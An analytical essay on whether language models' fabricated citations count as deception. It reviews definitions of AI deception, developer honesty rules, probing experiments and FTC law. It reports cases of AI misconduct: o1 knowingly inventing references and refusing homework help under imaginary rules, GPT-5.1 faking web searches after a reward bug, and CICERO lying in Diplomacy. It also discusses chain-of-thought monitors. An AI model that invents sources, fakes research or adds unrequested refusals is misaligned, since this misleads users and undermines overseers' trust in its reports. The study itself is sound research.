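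A system then strategically deceives someone if it causes them to hold a false belief, g-believes that the belief is false, and acts because it g-desires that they hold the belief and g-believes that its behaviour will make them hold it. A thermostat can't do this, because it has no states about what anyone believes.

According to Thormann, hallucinations fall outside the definition because they don't come from a desire for the listener to believe anything in particular. Learned reflexes also fall outside it. An opossum that plays dead whenever a predator appears misleads the predator, but it may have no state that represents the predator's beliefs. A model that adds a reference to every medical answer could be doing something similar. If it added references for trusting readers and left them out for readers likely to check, a reflex would explain its behavior much less well.

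However, the definition requires the system to g-believe that the claim is false, so it excludes anyone in Michael's position, who wants to be believed and has no idea whether the claim is true. That may be acceptable in an account of strategic deception, a term Thormann wants to reserve for flexible behaviour that could cause large-scale harm. But it is a serious gap for citations, because reckless invention is one of the most likely explanations for false ones.

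Thormann also admits that there isn't enough evidence that current models have the required desires. The paper suggests looking for an internal representation of another agent acquiring a false belief that the model activates when it gives a deceptive answer, and then disrupting that representation. If disrupting it made fabricated references rarer, that would be evidence that the model had produced them partly because of what the reader would believe.

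### Four mistaken inferences

A definition of deception doesn't help much if people misread the evidence that something meets it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses two coins. The first decides whether it announces that it will or won't trade on insider information, and the second whether it announces that it will or won't admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and won't admit it. This looks like deceit, but neither the first coin nor what the user will believe affects the second coin. Biased coins could make this outcome more common without making the program deceitful.

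Suppose a program flips one coin to decide whether to cite an imaginary paper and another to decide whether to warn the reader. About a quarter of its answers would contain a fabricated citation and no warning. Shkolnikov names four mistakes people can make in inferring a deceptive mechanism from outputs like these, and tests them on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

"Deferred commitment" is the mistake of treating a later report as proof of an earlier state. Suppose the user finds out about the grapefruit paper and asks why the model invented it, and the model replies that it wanted to sound more convincing. The model produced this apparent confession by continuing a conversation that now included an accusation. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so no run could contain its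 own secret choice. When asked later, the models named options spread across all ten. When the prompt had stated the secret choice, they gave it about 99.9% of the answer probability, so they could retain a choice that was really there. A plan to invent a source, written in the chain of thought before the reference appears, would be better evidence of intent than a later confession.

"Selection misattribution" is mistaking what the software picked for what the model favoured, which can differ because random sampling sometimes picks an unlikely continuation. Shkolnikov showed the models a factual record and asked yes-or-no questions about it. Where the sampling settings left the false answer possible, about one response in five was false, and this happened even when the model favoured the true answer. A model might give "I can't recall a source" the highest probability and still produce a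 journal's name by chance, after which an author and a title are likely to follow. Running the prompt many times and inspecting the probabilities would show whether this had happened. Chance sampling probably can't explain most fabricated citations, given how often Naboulsi's post-trained models produced them on request.

A model may also favour a false answer for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone. Overlooking this possibility is called "utility misattribution". In the grapefruit case, the invented title may just be the most likely string of words. Researchers can test for an aim to mislead by changing what the reader knows. Shkolnikov had the models play a trading agent that had received an inside tip, and varied whether the manager already knew about it. When the manager didn't know, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher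 for Qwen. The effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones.

For citations, one could tell the model either that the reader will look up every reference or that the reader cannot. If the model fabricated less only when told that the reader would check, its fabrication would seem to depend on the reader's ignorance. The instructions would need careful wording, because telling a model that someone will check its references also asks it to be accurate.

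The last mistake, "emergence misattribution", is to assume that the model devised the deceptive strategy itself. Someone who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. In the trading experiment, giving the models a motive to conceal the tip had much less effect than adding instructions on how to conceal it. The instructions raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. A model that invents references may likewise have learned to do so from example answers full of citations.

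This fourth point, about where a strategy came from, matters less for whether an act is deceptive than for deciding whom to blame and what to change in training. A person who learned to deceive from a parent still deceives. Under Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit, the objective can come from outside the system, as long as the system intends to mislead.

### The developers' own rules

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published honesty rules for their models both define dishonesty mainly by intention. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution has a rule against lying and active deception, which also covers false impressions "intentionally created" through technically true statements or selective framing. A model that cites an invented source in order to mislead clearly breaks this rule, but if it mistakes the source for a real one, the citation is an error and the rule doesn't apply.

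Under the constitution, Claude should also be calibrated and open about its confidence. Whether a model meets this requirement depends on what it knows, including what it knows about its own uncertainty, and not on whether it aims to mislead. A model with little reason to think that the grapefruit paper exists violates this requirement if it gives a full reference without a caveat. The reckless pharmacist would violate it too, because she gives a reference without knowing whether it is real.

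The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec have a similar structure. The rule against lying forbids misleading the user by "making intentionally untrue statements" or by deliberately withholding important information. Separate guidance on uncertainty ranks a confident wrong answer lowest, below a hedged wrong answer, which ranks below no answer. This ranking depends on whether the answer is right and how confidently the model states it, not on what the model intended. An invented reference without a caveat therefore falls into the worst category even if it isn't a lie.

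A user who trusts a made-up paper has the same false belief whether or not the model meant to mislead him, but both companies' rules count this as deception only if the model meant to. The requirements on confidence cover many of the unintentional cases, and a developer can enforce them without proving what the model intended.

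## Can a model tell that a reference it gives is false?

Whether a fabricated citation is a lie, a reckless guess or an honest mistake depends partly on what information the model has about it. Researchers have looked for that information in the model's chain of thought, its internal activity, and its answers to questions about the reference in a new conversation.

### Plans to invent a source

In a December 2024 system card, a report on a model's safety tests, OpenAI (2024) described using another model, GPT-4o, to monitor its reasoning model o1. OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to read o1's chain of thought and final answer and look for deception, defined as knowingly giving the user incorrect information, or leaving out something crucial.

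The monitor flagged 180 of 102,443 outputs. About half (91) concerned imaginary rules, as when the model decided that it wasn't allowed to help with homework and withheld the answer. In another 43, the model had made up information and its chain of thought contained evidence that it was aware of this. These "intentional hallucinations", as OpenAI called them, arose mostly when users asked for articles, websites or books that the model couldn't easily check without a web search.

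The monitor was 92% accurate on a small test set, but accuracy means little when deception is so rare. If the monitor had wrongly flagged 8% of honest outputs, it would have raised about 8,200 false alarms. It raised only 180 flags in total, so its false-alarm rate on these outputs must have been far below 8%, but even a tiny rate matters. Suppose that 100 outputs were deceptive, and the monitor caught 92 of them but wrongly flagged one honest output in a thousand. It would then have raised about 102 false alarms, and more than half of its flags would have been wrong. People can check 43 flagged outputs by reading them, but finding the cases the monitor missed would take much more work.

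It is also unclear which model the figures describe. OpenAI's September 2024 card for o1-preview, an early version of o1, lists the same number of outputs but 811 flags and 389 intentional hallucinations (OpenAI, 2024). The December card still describes the outputs as o1-preview's but attributes the results to o1. The blogger thezvi argues in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the December data don't reflect the model OpenAI released. The 43 cases are better evidence that such reasoning occurred than of how often it occurred.

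### Actual or plausible links

The September card has the clearest example. A user who had been discussing brownie recipes asked for more references. The chain of thought contained a plan to provide "actual or plausible links", followed by a reminder that the model couldn't retrieve actual addresses and so should format plausible ones. The answer listed twelve references that, according to OpenAI, did not exist.

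People who discussed the example online disagreed about what it showed. Some thought the contrast between "actual" and "plausible" showed the model was being deceptive. One of them asked o1-preview in a separate conversation what people want when they request references, and got the answer that they generally expect valid links. On this view, the model had the information that fake links would not satisfy the user, and gave them anyway.

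Sceptics replied that a model that can't retrieve a page may still be able to give its correct address. Models can reproduce many web addresses from their training data, and the first reference named a real baking site. "Plausible" might also have meant only "reasonable", as when someone recommends a page from memory and is fairly sure it exists.

I think the sceptics are right about belief, since nothing in the published reasoning identifies a particular link as false.

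 But the plan does treat working links as optional, so the model would meet Carson's looser condition on belief, though not the traditional one.

OpenAI found it encouraging that the monitor caught no case of o1-preview trying to deceive users "for reasons other than satisfying the user request". This exception is large, because an attempt to satisfy a request can still be deceptive. If a pharmacist invents a paper because a customer wants one, she still wants him to believe that it exists.

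The December card's example is weaker. A user asked for papers, and the model gave four on X-ray optics and related topics. OpenAI writes that the chain of thought suggests the model knew it couldn't find or make up references. But the published excerpt contains only a plan to give references on the topics under discussion, and OpenAI searched for just the first of the four papers.

A chain of thought may also leave things out. OpenAI warns in both cards that the chain of thought may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer, and in experiments that plant hints in questions, models often use a hint without mentioning it. A chain of thought with no doubts about a reference is therefore weak evidence that the model had no information suggesting the reference was false.

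### What later system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that a newer monitor, run on conversations representative of real use, flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from the reasoning model o3 and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version. These rates can't be compared with the much lower 2024 ones, because the monitor, the conversations and the definition of deception had all changed. The definition now covered any answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions.

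On an internal test set, 81% of the new monitor's flags were correct (its precision), and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations (its recall). These figures are more useful than a single accuracy score, but precision falls if deception is rarer in real use than in the test set.

GPT-5 did worse than o3 in only one category, which concerned citations. GPT-5 sometimes omitted citations that its instructions required. OpenAI adds that many of these cases had no relevant source to cite. In those cases, leaving out the citation seems more honest than inventing one, even if it breaks an instruction.

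OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) tracks "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" as a form of deception that OpenAI had earlier found in GPT-5.1. A forum commenter, Jayjader, quotes an OpenAI passage that seems to describe the same behaviour. According to the passage, a bug in training had rewarded superficial use of the web tool, so GPT-5.1 used the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. This accounted for most of its deceptive behaviour at release. The search was a false sign that the model had checked something, and training fairly clearly rewarded this appearance of research.

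OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.4 could follow instructions about its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. It succeeded in only 0.3% of 10,000-character chains. A model this bad at controlling its reasoning on request is probably not carefully hiding any plans from a monitor when it invents sources, although its reasoning could still be incomplete for other reasons.

### Reading the model's internal activity

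Besides the experiments on training and prompts, Naboulsi tested whether a model's internal activity differs between real and fabricated citations. The tests used probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on that activity.

The results use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen fabricated citation a higher "fabricated" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a probe that ranked every pair correctly would score 1. Because it compares pairs, AUROC doesn't depend on how common fabrications are, so it doesn't measure what share of a probe's flags would be wrong in practice.

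The model was the released version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit on the available hardware. Naboulsi had planned to use a 70-billion-parameter model but lacked the computing power. The first probe was trained on 4,026 general statements to separate true ones from false ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.95 on statements it hadn't seen, but only 0.43 on the model's citations. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored between 0.40 and 0.63, so 0.43 is no different from chance.

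A second probe, trained on 2,294 citations, did much better. It scored 0.89 on 2,293 other citations from different questions, which means that when given one fabricated and one real citation, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time.

Naboulsi also checked whether the probe was only detecting hard questions, which might lead to more fabrications. Naboulsi measured difficulty by how often the base model gave any citation in its four answers to a question. A probe trained to predict this measure scored only 0.52 at separating fabricated citations from real ones. Among questions about obscure or non-existent works, the citation probe scored 0.90 and the difficulty probe 0.53. The measure is crude, since four answers allow only five levels and base models rarely cite anything, but the gap is large.

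The probe may still be detecting something other than whether a paper exists. The real papers that a model cites often appeared many times in its training data, so the probe could be detecting familiarity. It could also be detecting wording, if invented titles tend to be more generic. Training a classifier on only the text of the references would help test the wording explanation. If the classifier did nearly as well as the probe, the model's internal activity would add little information.

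The probe also doesn't show that the signal existed before the model began to write the reference, because it averages activity over all the words in a citation. The signal may have emerged only as the model wrote an unlikely combination of authors and title.

### Neurons linked to wrong details

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) found that models don't seem to have a single internal signal for "this paper doesn't exist" that shows up in every part of a reference. Chen, Quan and colleagues had nine models write 108,000 computer science references from memory and checked each title, author list, year, venue and DOI (a standard article identifier). The models got the authors wrong most often. When a prompt asked for 15 references, no model got more than 14% of the author lists right.

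They then trained a separate probe for each citation field, such as title or author, on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The probes had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on their own fields but only 0.46 to 0.59 on others, so a probe that could spot a wrong title was almost useless for spotting a wrong author. This looks more like several separate failures of recall than a single judgement that the paper is fake. It doesn't contradict Naboulsi's result, because a probe that averages over a whole citation could combine several signals. Chen and colleagues also counted mistakes in the details of real papers, which Naboulsi mostly didn't treat as fabrication.

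To test whether the signals affect what the model writes, Chen and colleagues searched about 1.8 million neurons for those whose activity best predicted errors, and kept between 30 and 224 for each field. They then switched these neurons off, or multiplied their activity by four, while the model wrote new references. The table shows the share of correct entries in the field each intervention targeted.

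| Field | No change | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off | Selected neurons × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Switching off the selected neurons made titles and authors more accurate, barely changed the accuracy of DOIs, and made years and venues slightly less accurate. Each condition covered at most 100 references, so the two clear gains amount to about six references each. These gains are still more significant than their size suggests, because switching off random neurons reduced accuracy in every field.

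Amplification had larger effects, but the random control covered only switching neurons off. Multiplying random neurons by four might also do damage. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero, which suggests that it disrupted more than the recall of titles.

These neurons seem to contribute to errors, which is different from detecting them. If they signaled doubt, amplifying them might make the model hold back, but the experiment couldn't show this because the output format required the model to fill in all five fields.

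### Asking again in a new conversation

Anyone can try a simpler test by asking the model about the reference in a new conversation. The earlier answer is no longer in the model's context, so the model can't simply continue from it.

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tried two ways of checking a reference by questioning the model. In the direct version, they asked the model ten times whether a paper with that title exists and recorded the share of "yes" answers. In the indirect version, they asked in three separate conversations who wrote the paper and compared the answers. The idea comes from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. Several witnesses may all say "yes" to a leading question, but they are less likely to invent the same details.

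Six models each produced 1,000 titles on computer science topics, and researchers used a web search to check which were real. GPT-4 had invented 47% of its titles. Asking GPT-4 whether a title existed distinguished real titles from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.89 for the best wording of the question. Asking it who wrote the paper had an AUROC of 0.88, and combining the two methods did better still. Asking for authors worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Neither method worked well for the smaller Llama 2 models or GPT-3.

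GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three conversations it named Hillier and Lieberman as the authors. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*, so a consistent answer can come from a good guess based on the title. A model can also give inconsistent answers about a real paper, because it may recognise the paper without being able to recall who wrote it.

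More recently, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* applied the same idea to a larger set of ten models from seven providers and found that two filters reduced the share of fabricated references. One keeps references that recur in the responses to the same prompt, and the other keeps those that several models give. Both rely on invented references varying more than the real ones that models recall.

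Models still seem mostly to invent false references rather than recall them from training text. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, 55.4% of responses contained a fabricated reference, but models rarely reproduced parts of the fabrications already circulating in published papers. If those fabrications become common in training text, models may start to recall them consistently. Asking a model again would then produce the same false reference, which would make it look real.

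### Does the model know?

Agrawal and colleagues write that a model can be said to "know" when it is hallucinating a reference, in the sense their tests measure. They suggest that the problem may be how systems generate text rather than what models have learned. Naboulsi is stricter, saying the probe result doesn't show that the model knows or represents that a citation is fake.

The two positions are compatible because the tests measure different things. Suppose a pharmacist's voice slows slightly whenever she names a paper she only half remembers. A colleague could learn to spot her bad references from this, even if she had never noticed it herself. The colleague's success wouldn't mean that the pharmacist knows her reference is bad. Similarly, a researcher may be able to use a probe to detect a model's false references without the model knowing they are false.

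Asking the model again whether a reference exists comes closer to testing for knowledge, since the model itself gives the answer. If GPT-4 usually answers that its invented papers don't exist, it has information it can use when asked the right question. But it may not have used that information when it wrote the reference, just as people can misspell a word and see the mistake only when someone points to it. Shkolnikov's warning about treating later reports as proof of earlier states applies here too.

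A better experiment would combine the methods. Just before the model writes a reference, researchers could strengthen or weaken the signal that a citation probe reads, while leaving the model free to decline. If the model declined or added warnings more often when the signal was stronger, and less often when it was weaker, the signal would be working like doubt. If only the accuracy of the details changed, it would be hard to call the signal knowledge that the paper is fake.

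Even that result wouldn't show that the model meant to mislead, because a model with usable doubts about the grapefruit paper might cite it only to comply with the request. Probing for fabrication or asking about authors doesn't test whether the model gave the reference because of what the reader would believe. A chain of thought could provide that evidence if it contained a plan that relied on the user not checking, but the published brownie reasoning is about how the links should look and doesn't mention what the user will think.

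## Is a false mark deception if a misleading effect is enough?

An effect-based definition of deception doesn't require proof of what the model intended. If a false belief were enough, the invented reference would count as deception, because the grapefruit user came to believe in a paper that doesn't exist. But most researchers who drop intent require something else instead, usually a regular pattern or a benefit to the deceiver, and whether the invented reference counts depends on which definition is used.

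### Patterns that serve something other than truth

*AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than truth. One of its examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. CICERO went offline for ten minutes during a game, and when a human player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues count this as deception because CICERO's falsehoods formed a pattern that helped it win, which can be shown without establishing what CICERO believed.

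Inventing references can be systematic only if a model does it repeatedly. When Naboulsi asked post-trained models for citations, about 74% of their answers included at least one fabricated citation. The definition's other condition, an outcome other than truth, is easy to meet because Park and colleagues count pleasing users and imitating text as such outcomes. A model that names a journal because medical answers usually name one is imitating text.

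Yet Park and colleagues also write that chatbot confabulations don't involve an AI systematically manipulating anyone. They treat strategic deception as the paradigm case and call imitation "more complex". Perhaps the difference is between scattered errors and errors that mostly go in one direction. A model that dates papers too early about as often as too late makes scattered errors, while one that often invents papers but seldom denies that a real one exists errs in the direction that makes its answers look better.

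To reduce risk, Park and colleagues suggest asking whether people would call the same pattern deceptive in a human. If a pharmacist invented references in three out of four answers, her customers would certainly call her a fraud. But this comparison brings intent back in, since part of their reason would be that a person who invents that many papers must know she is doing it.

### Signals that pay off

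Biologists have a similar problem with animals, whose intentions are also hard to establish. Many hoverflies have the yellow and black stripes of a wasp but no sting. A bird that has learned to avoid wasps also avoids these hoverflies. Biologists call this mimicry deceptive, even though the hoverfly doesn't need to know anything about birds for it to work.

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, adapt a definition from this field. A sender deceives a receiver if the receiver responds to a signal in a way that fits its normal meaning, the sender benefits from that response, and that meaning is false in this case. The grapefruit user responds to a reference by trusting the advice. A reference normally means that somebody did a study, but here nobody did. It remains unclear how the model benefits.

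For Taylor and Bergen, a language model benefits if the false signal helps it carry out the instructions in its prompt. They also require the output to contradict a truth available to the model from its training data or the prompt. They had 18 models play two-player games for points, in which the model chose an action and told the other player what it had chosen. In one version, the other player had already moved, so a false message could achieve nothing. Every model misreported its choice in some conditions, and models generally did so more often when misreporting could earn them points. This kind of comparison tests for benefit without assuming anything about intent.

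By this definition, the grapefruit reference probably isn't deception. The user asked for a real source, and his believing that a fake one is real doesn't fulfil that request. It might be deception if the company had instructed the chatbot to reassure customers and the chatbot had information that the paper didn't exist.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, give a more formal version. At time *t*, a sender emits a signal *Y*, and the receiver forms a belief *X* and takes an action *A*. The signal is deceptive if:

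1. *A* brings the sender an actual or potential gain;
2. *A* is a rational response for someone who believes *X*;
3. *X* is out of line with what the sender believes.

The third condition is surprising in a definition meant to avoid claims about a model's mind. Elsewhere in the survey, Chen, Fang and colleagues write only that the receiver's belief must be false. The difference matters for citations because the user's belief in the paper is false, but it conflicts with the model's belief only if the model has one. The experiments with probes and repeated questions did not settle whether it does.

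Chen, Fang and colleagues also set hallucination apart from deception, and their example of a hallucination is a citation to a work that doesn't exist. If the model simply lacks access to real references, they call the result "an error, not a strategy". It remains an error if an invented reference happens to please a user. It becomes deception, still without any proof of intent, if it passes three tests:

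- *Adaptivity*: the false signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender.
- *Persistence*: it recurs in similar situations and grows stronger over time.
- *Causal impact*: it changes what receivers believe and do, to the sender's benefit, in controlled experiments.

There is good evidence that fabricated citations are persistent. Naboulsi found them in all three original model families and all three fields, and they became more common over post-training. The evidence on adaptivity is weaker, because fabrication rose when users asked for sources, and the models could simply have been following that request. To test causal impact, researchers could show raters the same answer with and without its false reference, and check whether they score the version with the reference higher because they think the paper is real. Until someone does this, it is too early to call invented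 references either mere errors or a strategy.

The survey treats bullshit, meaning indifference to the truth, in the same way. It isn't deception if any gain is accidental, but it can become deception if it reliably attracts users and the number of users influences which model a company deploys.

### Can reward during training be the benefit?

A chatbot has no obvious benefit equivalent to a hoverfly's survival. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, discusses a proposal by Kenton and colleagues to look for the benefit in the model's training objective, or in goals that researchers infer from its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Tarsney finds the training objective too narrow, and thinks inferring goals brings back most of the difficulties of attributing preferences to a machine.

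Suppose the model cites an invented paper to the grapefruit user because raters in post-training mistook such papers for real ones and preferred answers that cited them. If reward counts as a benefit, this looks like mimicry. Hoverflies have stripes because birds mistook their ancestors for wasps, and in the same way the model would give false references because raters mistook earlier ones for real.

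The case against is that the model gains nothing from this user in the conversation, unlike the hoverfly, which gains from the bird in front of it. The user gives no score, and the model's parameters stay the same whether or not he skips the pharmacist. If the company later trains on his approval, a future version of the model might be said to benefit, and Chen, Fang and colleagues would allow this because they include potential and indirect gains. But then almost any answer that pleases a user brings the sender a gain, and the condition no longer excludes much.

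The comparison with mimicry also requires that somebody was fooled during training. Most of the rise in fabrication that Naboulsi measured came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference signal could reward a convincing fake. Even during preference optimisation, an automatic scorer that only counts references would reward fabrication without having any beliefs about the papers.

Reward can reasonably count as the benefit, but only for the part of the habit that exists because evaluators mistook false references for real ones. Two models could therefore give the grapefruit user identical answers and only one be deceptive, because their habits arose differently in training. Definitions of this kind avoid questions about the model's mind but raise difficult ones about its training history.

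### What a better-informed reader would believe

Tarsney's own definition doesn't require a benefit. Under it, a statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the reader's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", where she has seen all the relevant public information and has had enough time to think about it. Tarsney doesn't assume that she reasons well, because he wants researchers to be able to put people in these conditions, at least approximately.

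Suppose the grapefruit user starts out 50% confident that an occasional glass is safe, and the chatbot's answer raises his confidence to 90%. If he would settle on 80% after seeing all the evidence, the answer has moved him from 30 points away to 10, so it isn't deceptive about the juice. But the answer is deceptive about the juice if he would settle on 60%, because he was 10 points away and is now 30.

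The reference makes the user almost certain that the paper exists, when searching the databases would have made him almost certain that it doesn't. The answer is therefore deceptive about its source, even if it improves his beliefs about the juice. This seems right, since a chatbot that invents evidence for good advice still misleads people about the evidence.

Tarsney compares the reader's beliefs with the beliefs she herself would endorse, not with what an authority considers true or rational. Under an authority's standard, a system could hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects to preserve the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, and still count as honest.

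Like the others, Tarsney separates hallucination from deception. He calls hallucination a capabilities problem, which should improve as models do, and deception an alignment problem, which may get worse. But his definition of deception doesn't exclude hallucinations, and an invented reference meets it whatever the cause.

| Definition | What it requires besides a false belief | Verdict on the grapefruit reference |
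|---|---|---|
| Dictionary sense | Nothing | Deception |
| Tarsney | A tendency to mislead, judged against what informed readers would endorse | Deceptive about the paper, possibly not about the juice |
| Park and colleagues | A systematic pattern that serves something other than truth | Deception if the reference is part of such a pattern |
| Chen, Fang and colleagues | A reliable benefit to the sender from the receiver's response | An error unless the three tests show otherwise |
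| Taylor and Bergen | A conflict with truth available to the model, and help in following its instructions | Probably not deception |

### Stopped clocks, careless readers and honest mistakes

A stopped clock that makes a passenger miss his train has caused a false belief, so in the dictionary sense it has deceived him. Critics can fairly object that a word that covers broken clocks isn't much use for assessing AI systems. Definitions that require the deceiver to benefit exclude the clock, which gains nothing from the passenger's mistake. Tarsney excludes it only by limiting his definition to the output of AI systems. He can accept this because he is proposing a stricter standard for AI and is willing to cover behaviour that people wouldn't ordinarily call deceptive.

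Some clocks are harder to dismiss than a stopped one. A factory might make clocks that run at slightly different speeds, and make more of whichever ones shops reorder. If shops reorder the slow clocks because customers lose track of time and stay longer, after a few years most of the factory's clocks will run slow, although nobody planned it. If models invent references because raters were fooled by earlier ones, the references are more like these slow clocks than the stopped one.

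If causing any false belief counts as deception, a sufficiently careless reader can make any output deceptive. For example, someone might read a short story in which a fictional doctor quotes a study, then repeat the finding to a pharmacist as fact. Tarsney avoids this problem by requiring that a statement *tend* to mislead the people it addresses, while Chen, Fang and colleagues require the receiver to act rationally on the belief.

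Readers who trust too easily aren't always being careless. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues) studies what the media scholar Simone Natale calls "banal" deception, which doesn't require the machine to have a motive. It arises because people accept most of what they read unless something seems wrong, and designers can build products that exploit this. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) uses the same idea to examine users' part in being deceived, and discusses adding friction to protect them. Users can take part in their own deception without being to blame for it. Participants in Zhan and colleagues' study mostly held developers and hosting platforms responsible for ChatGPT's misleading answers, and users to a lesser extent.

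The same study uses "deceptive" so broadly that the word would cover most teachers and textbooks. In a survey of 220 people, the most common kinds of "deceptive" information were oversimplified answers, which 54% had encountered, and outdated answers, which 42% had encountered.

The most serious objection is that an honest mistake gets the same name as a strategy. In an extended abstract of *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Tom-Felix Berger argues that behavioural definitions include simple cases that pose less danger, and give researchers little help in deciding which internal mechanisms to look for. The wrong label can also lead to the wrong remedy. Chen, Fang and colleagues recommend better calibration and data for hallucination, but adversarial testing and governance for deception. A team that treated every false reference as strategic might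 spend months looking for a hidden plan when a database search would have fixed the problem.

One reply is to add a standard of care. Tarsney discusses a proposal by Evans and colleagues that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that systems of their time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard excuses some errors, and it doesn't require proof of intent. Many fabricated citations would be negligent under it, since GPT-4 could usually distinguish its invented titles from real ones when Agrawal and colleagues asked it again. A false reference copied from an apparently sound bibliography might not be. Tarsney supports the standard but considers it too weak on its own, because a system can mislead people without stating a falsehood, for instance by citing a real paper that is about a different medicine from the one being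 discussed.

### The reasonable consumer

US consumer protection law has used an effect-based standard for decades. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive acts or practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. In a policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out what every case must involve:

- a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead;
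- a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- a *material* point, meaning one likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does about a product.

Intent is not one of these, although evidence of intent can help to prove them. For instance, if a company meant its advertisement to convey a certain message, the FTC presumes that consumers can reasonably read it that way. The FTC also does not have to show that anyone was deceived, only that deception was likely. In this respect the law is broader than Park and colleagues' definition, which requires that people actually form false beliefs.

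The law judges a practice by how it affects reasonable consumers, so a careless reader's mistake isn't enough to make it deceptive. The FTC quotes a 1963 decision about people who believe that all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark. A bakery doesn't deceive them by using the name, because their misunderstanding is unreasonable and only an insignificant and unrepresentative group shares it. But a reading can be reasonable even if most people don't share it, and a practice that misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers is deceptive.

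Whether a claim misleads also depends on its audience. If a company advertises a cure to terminally ill people, the FTC considers how the claim affects an ordinary member of that group. By the same reasoning, a fake reference in an app for patients should be judged by its effect on patients, even if a pharmacologist would spot it at once.

The grapefruit reference seems to meet all three conditions. It represents that a paper exists and supports the advice. A person can reasonably believe this, though it would take experiments to find out how many users do. The FTC generally treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material, and this user changed his behaviour because of the reference.

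An older part of the law fits citations even better. The FTC considers an advertisement deceptive if the advertiser has no reasonable basis for an objective claim, because the claim implies that there is one and so misleads consumers who rely on it. An invented reference in a medical answer similarly misleads readers about what the answer is based on.

### From companies to models

The main limit on the comparison is that the FTC brings cases against businesses. In a case about the grapefruit answer, it would have to show that the company had misled its customers, perhaps by advertising well-sourced medical advice while its chatbot regularly made up the sources. A ruling against the company wouldn't establish whether the model was honest, and the company might even be able to comply by changing only its advertising. If a hobbyist ran the same model for friends, Section 5 probably wouldn't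 apply, although the reference would be just as false.

The tests for likely effect, reasonable readers and materiality are easier to apply to a model's outputs, because they concern the reader. Researchers can use them without deciding who is liable. For example, they can ask whether a false licence number would mislead a reasonable patient, or whether a smudged watermark would change what anyone does with a picture.

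In 2026 the FTC moved towards judging AI outputs as well as advertising. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the agency's earlier AI initiatives mostly concerned companies' claims about what their systems could do. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which was still a proposal at the end of August, would also cover how companies shape answers. When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) argued that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims.

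The proposal treats hallucinations differently. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), it attributes them to limits of technology and resources, not to design decisions, and concludes that they don't raise Section 5 concerns by themselves. This is close to Chen, Fang and colleagues' distinction and has the same problem with citations. Developers choose what training rewards, so if they reward answers for having sources and never check those sources, the resulting false references are partly due to a design decision, though not an ideological one.

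A group of State Attorneys General (2026) opposed the proposal because they thought it assumed that AI outputs are inherently neutral and reliable. The digital rights group EFF (2026) and its allies objected that it would make the FTC the judge of which outputs are accurate enough. Their worry is serious for political and scientific disputes, and Tarsney has a similar reason for measuring people's beliefs against what they would themselves endorse. It matters much less for fabricated citations, because anyone can look up whether a paper exists. It is harder to judge whether a real study supports the claim it is cited for, since experts can disagree.

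## What do users infer from citations in a model's answer?

If a misleading effect is enough for deception, the verdict on the grapefruit reference depends on what its reader comes to believe. A citation can invite at least four inferences:

- *Existence*: somebody wrote this paper and a journal published it.
- *Consultation*: the model read the paper, or took its answer from it.
- *Support*: the paper backs the claim about grapefruit juice.
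- *Truth*: the claim is correct.

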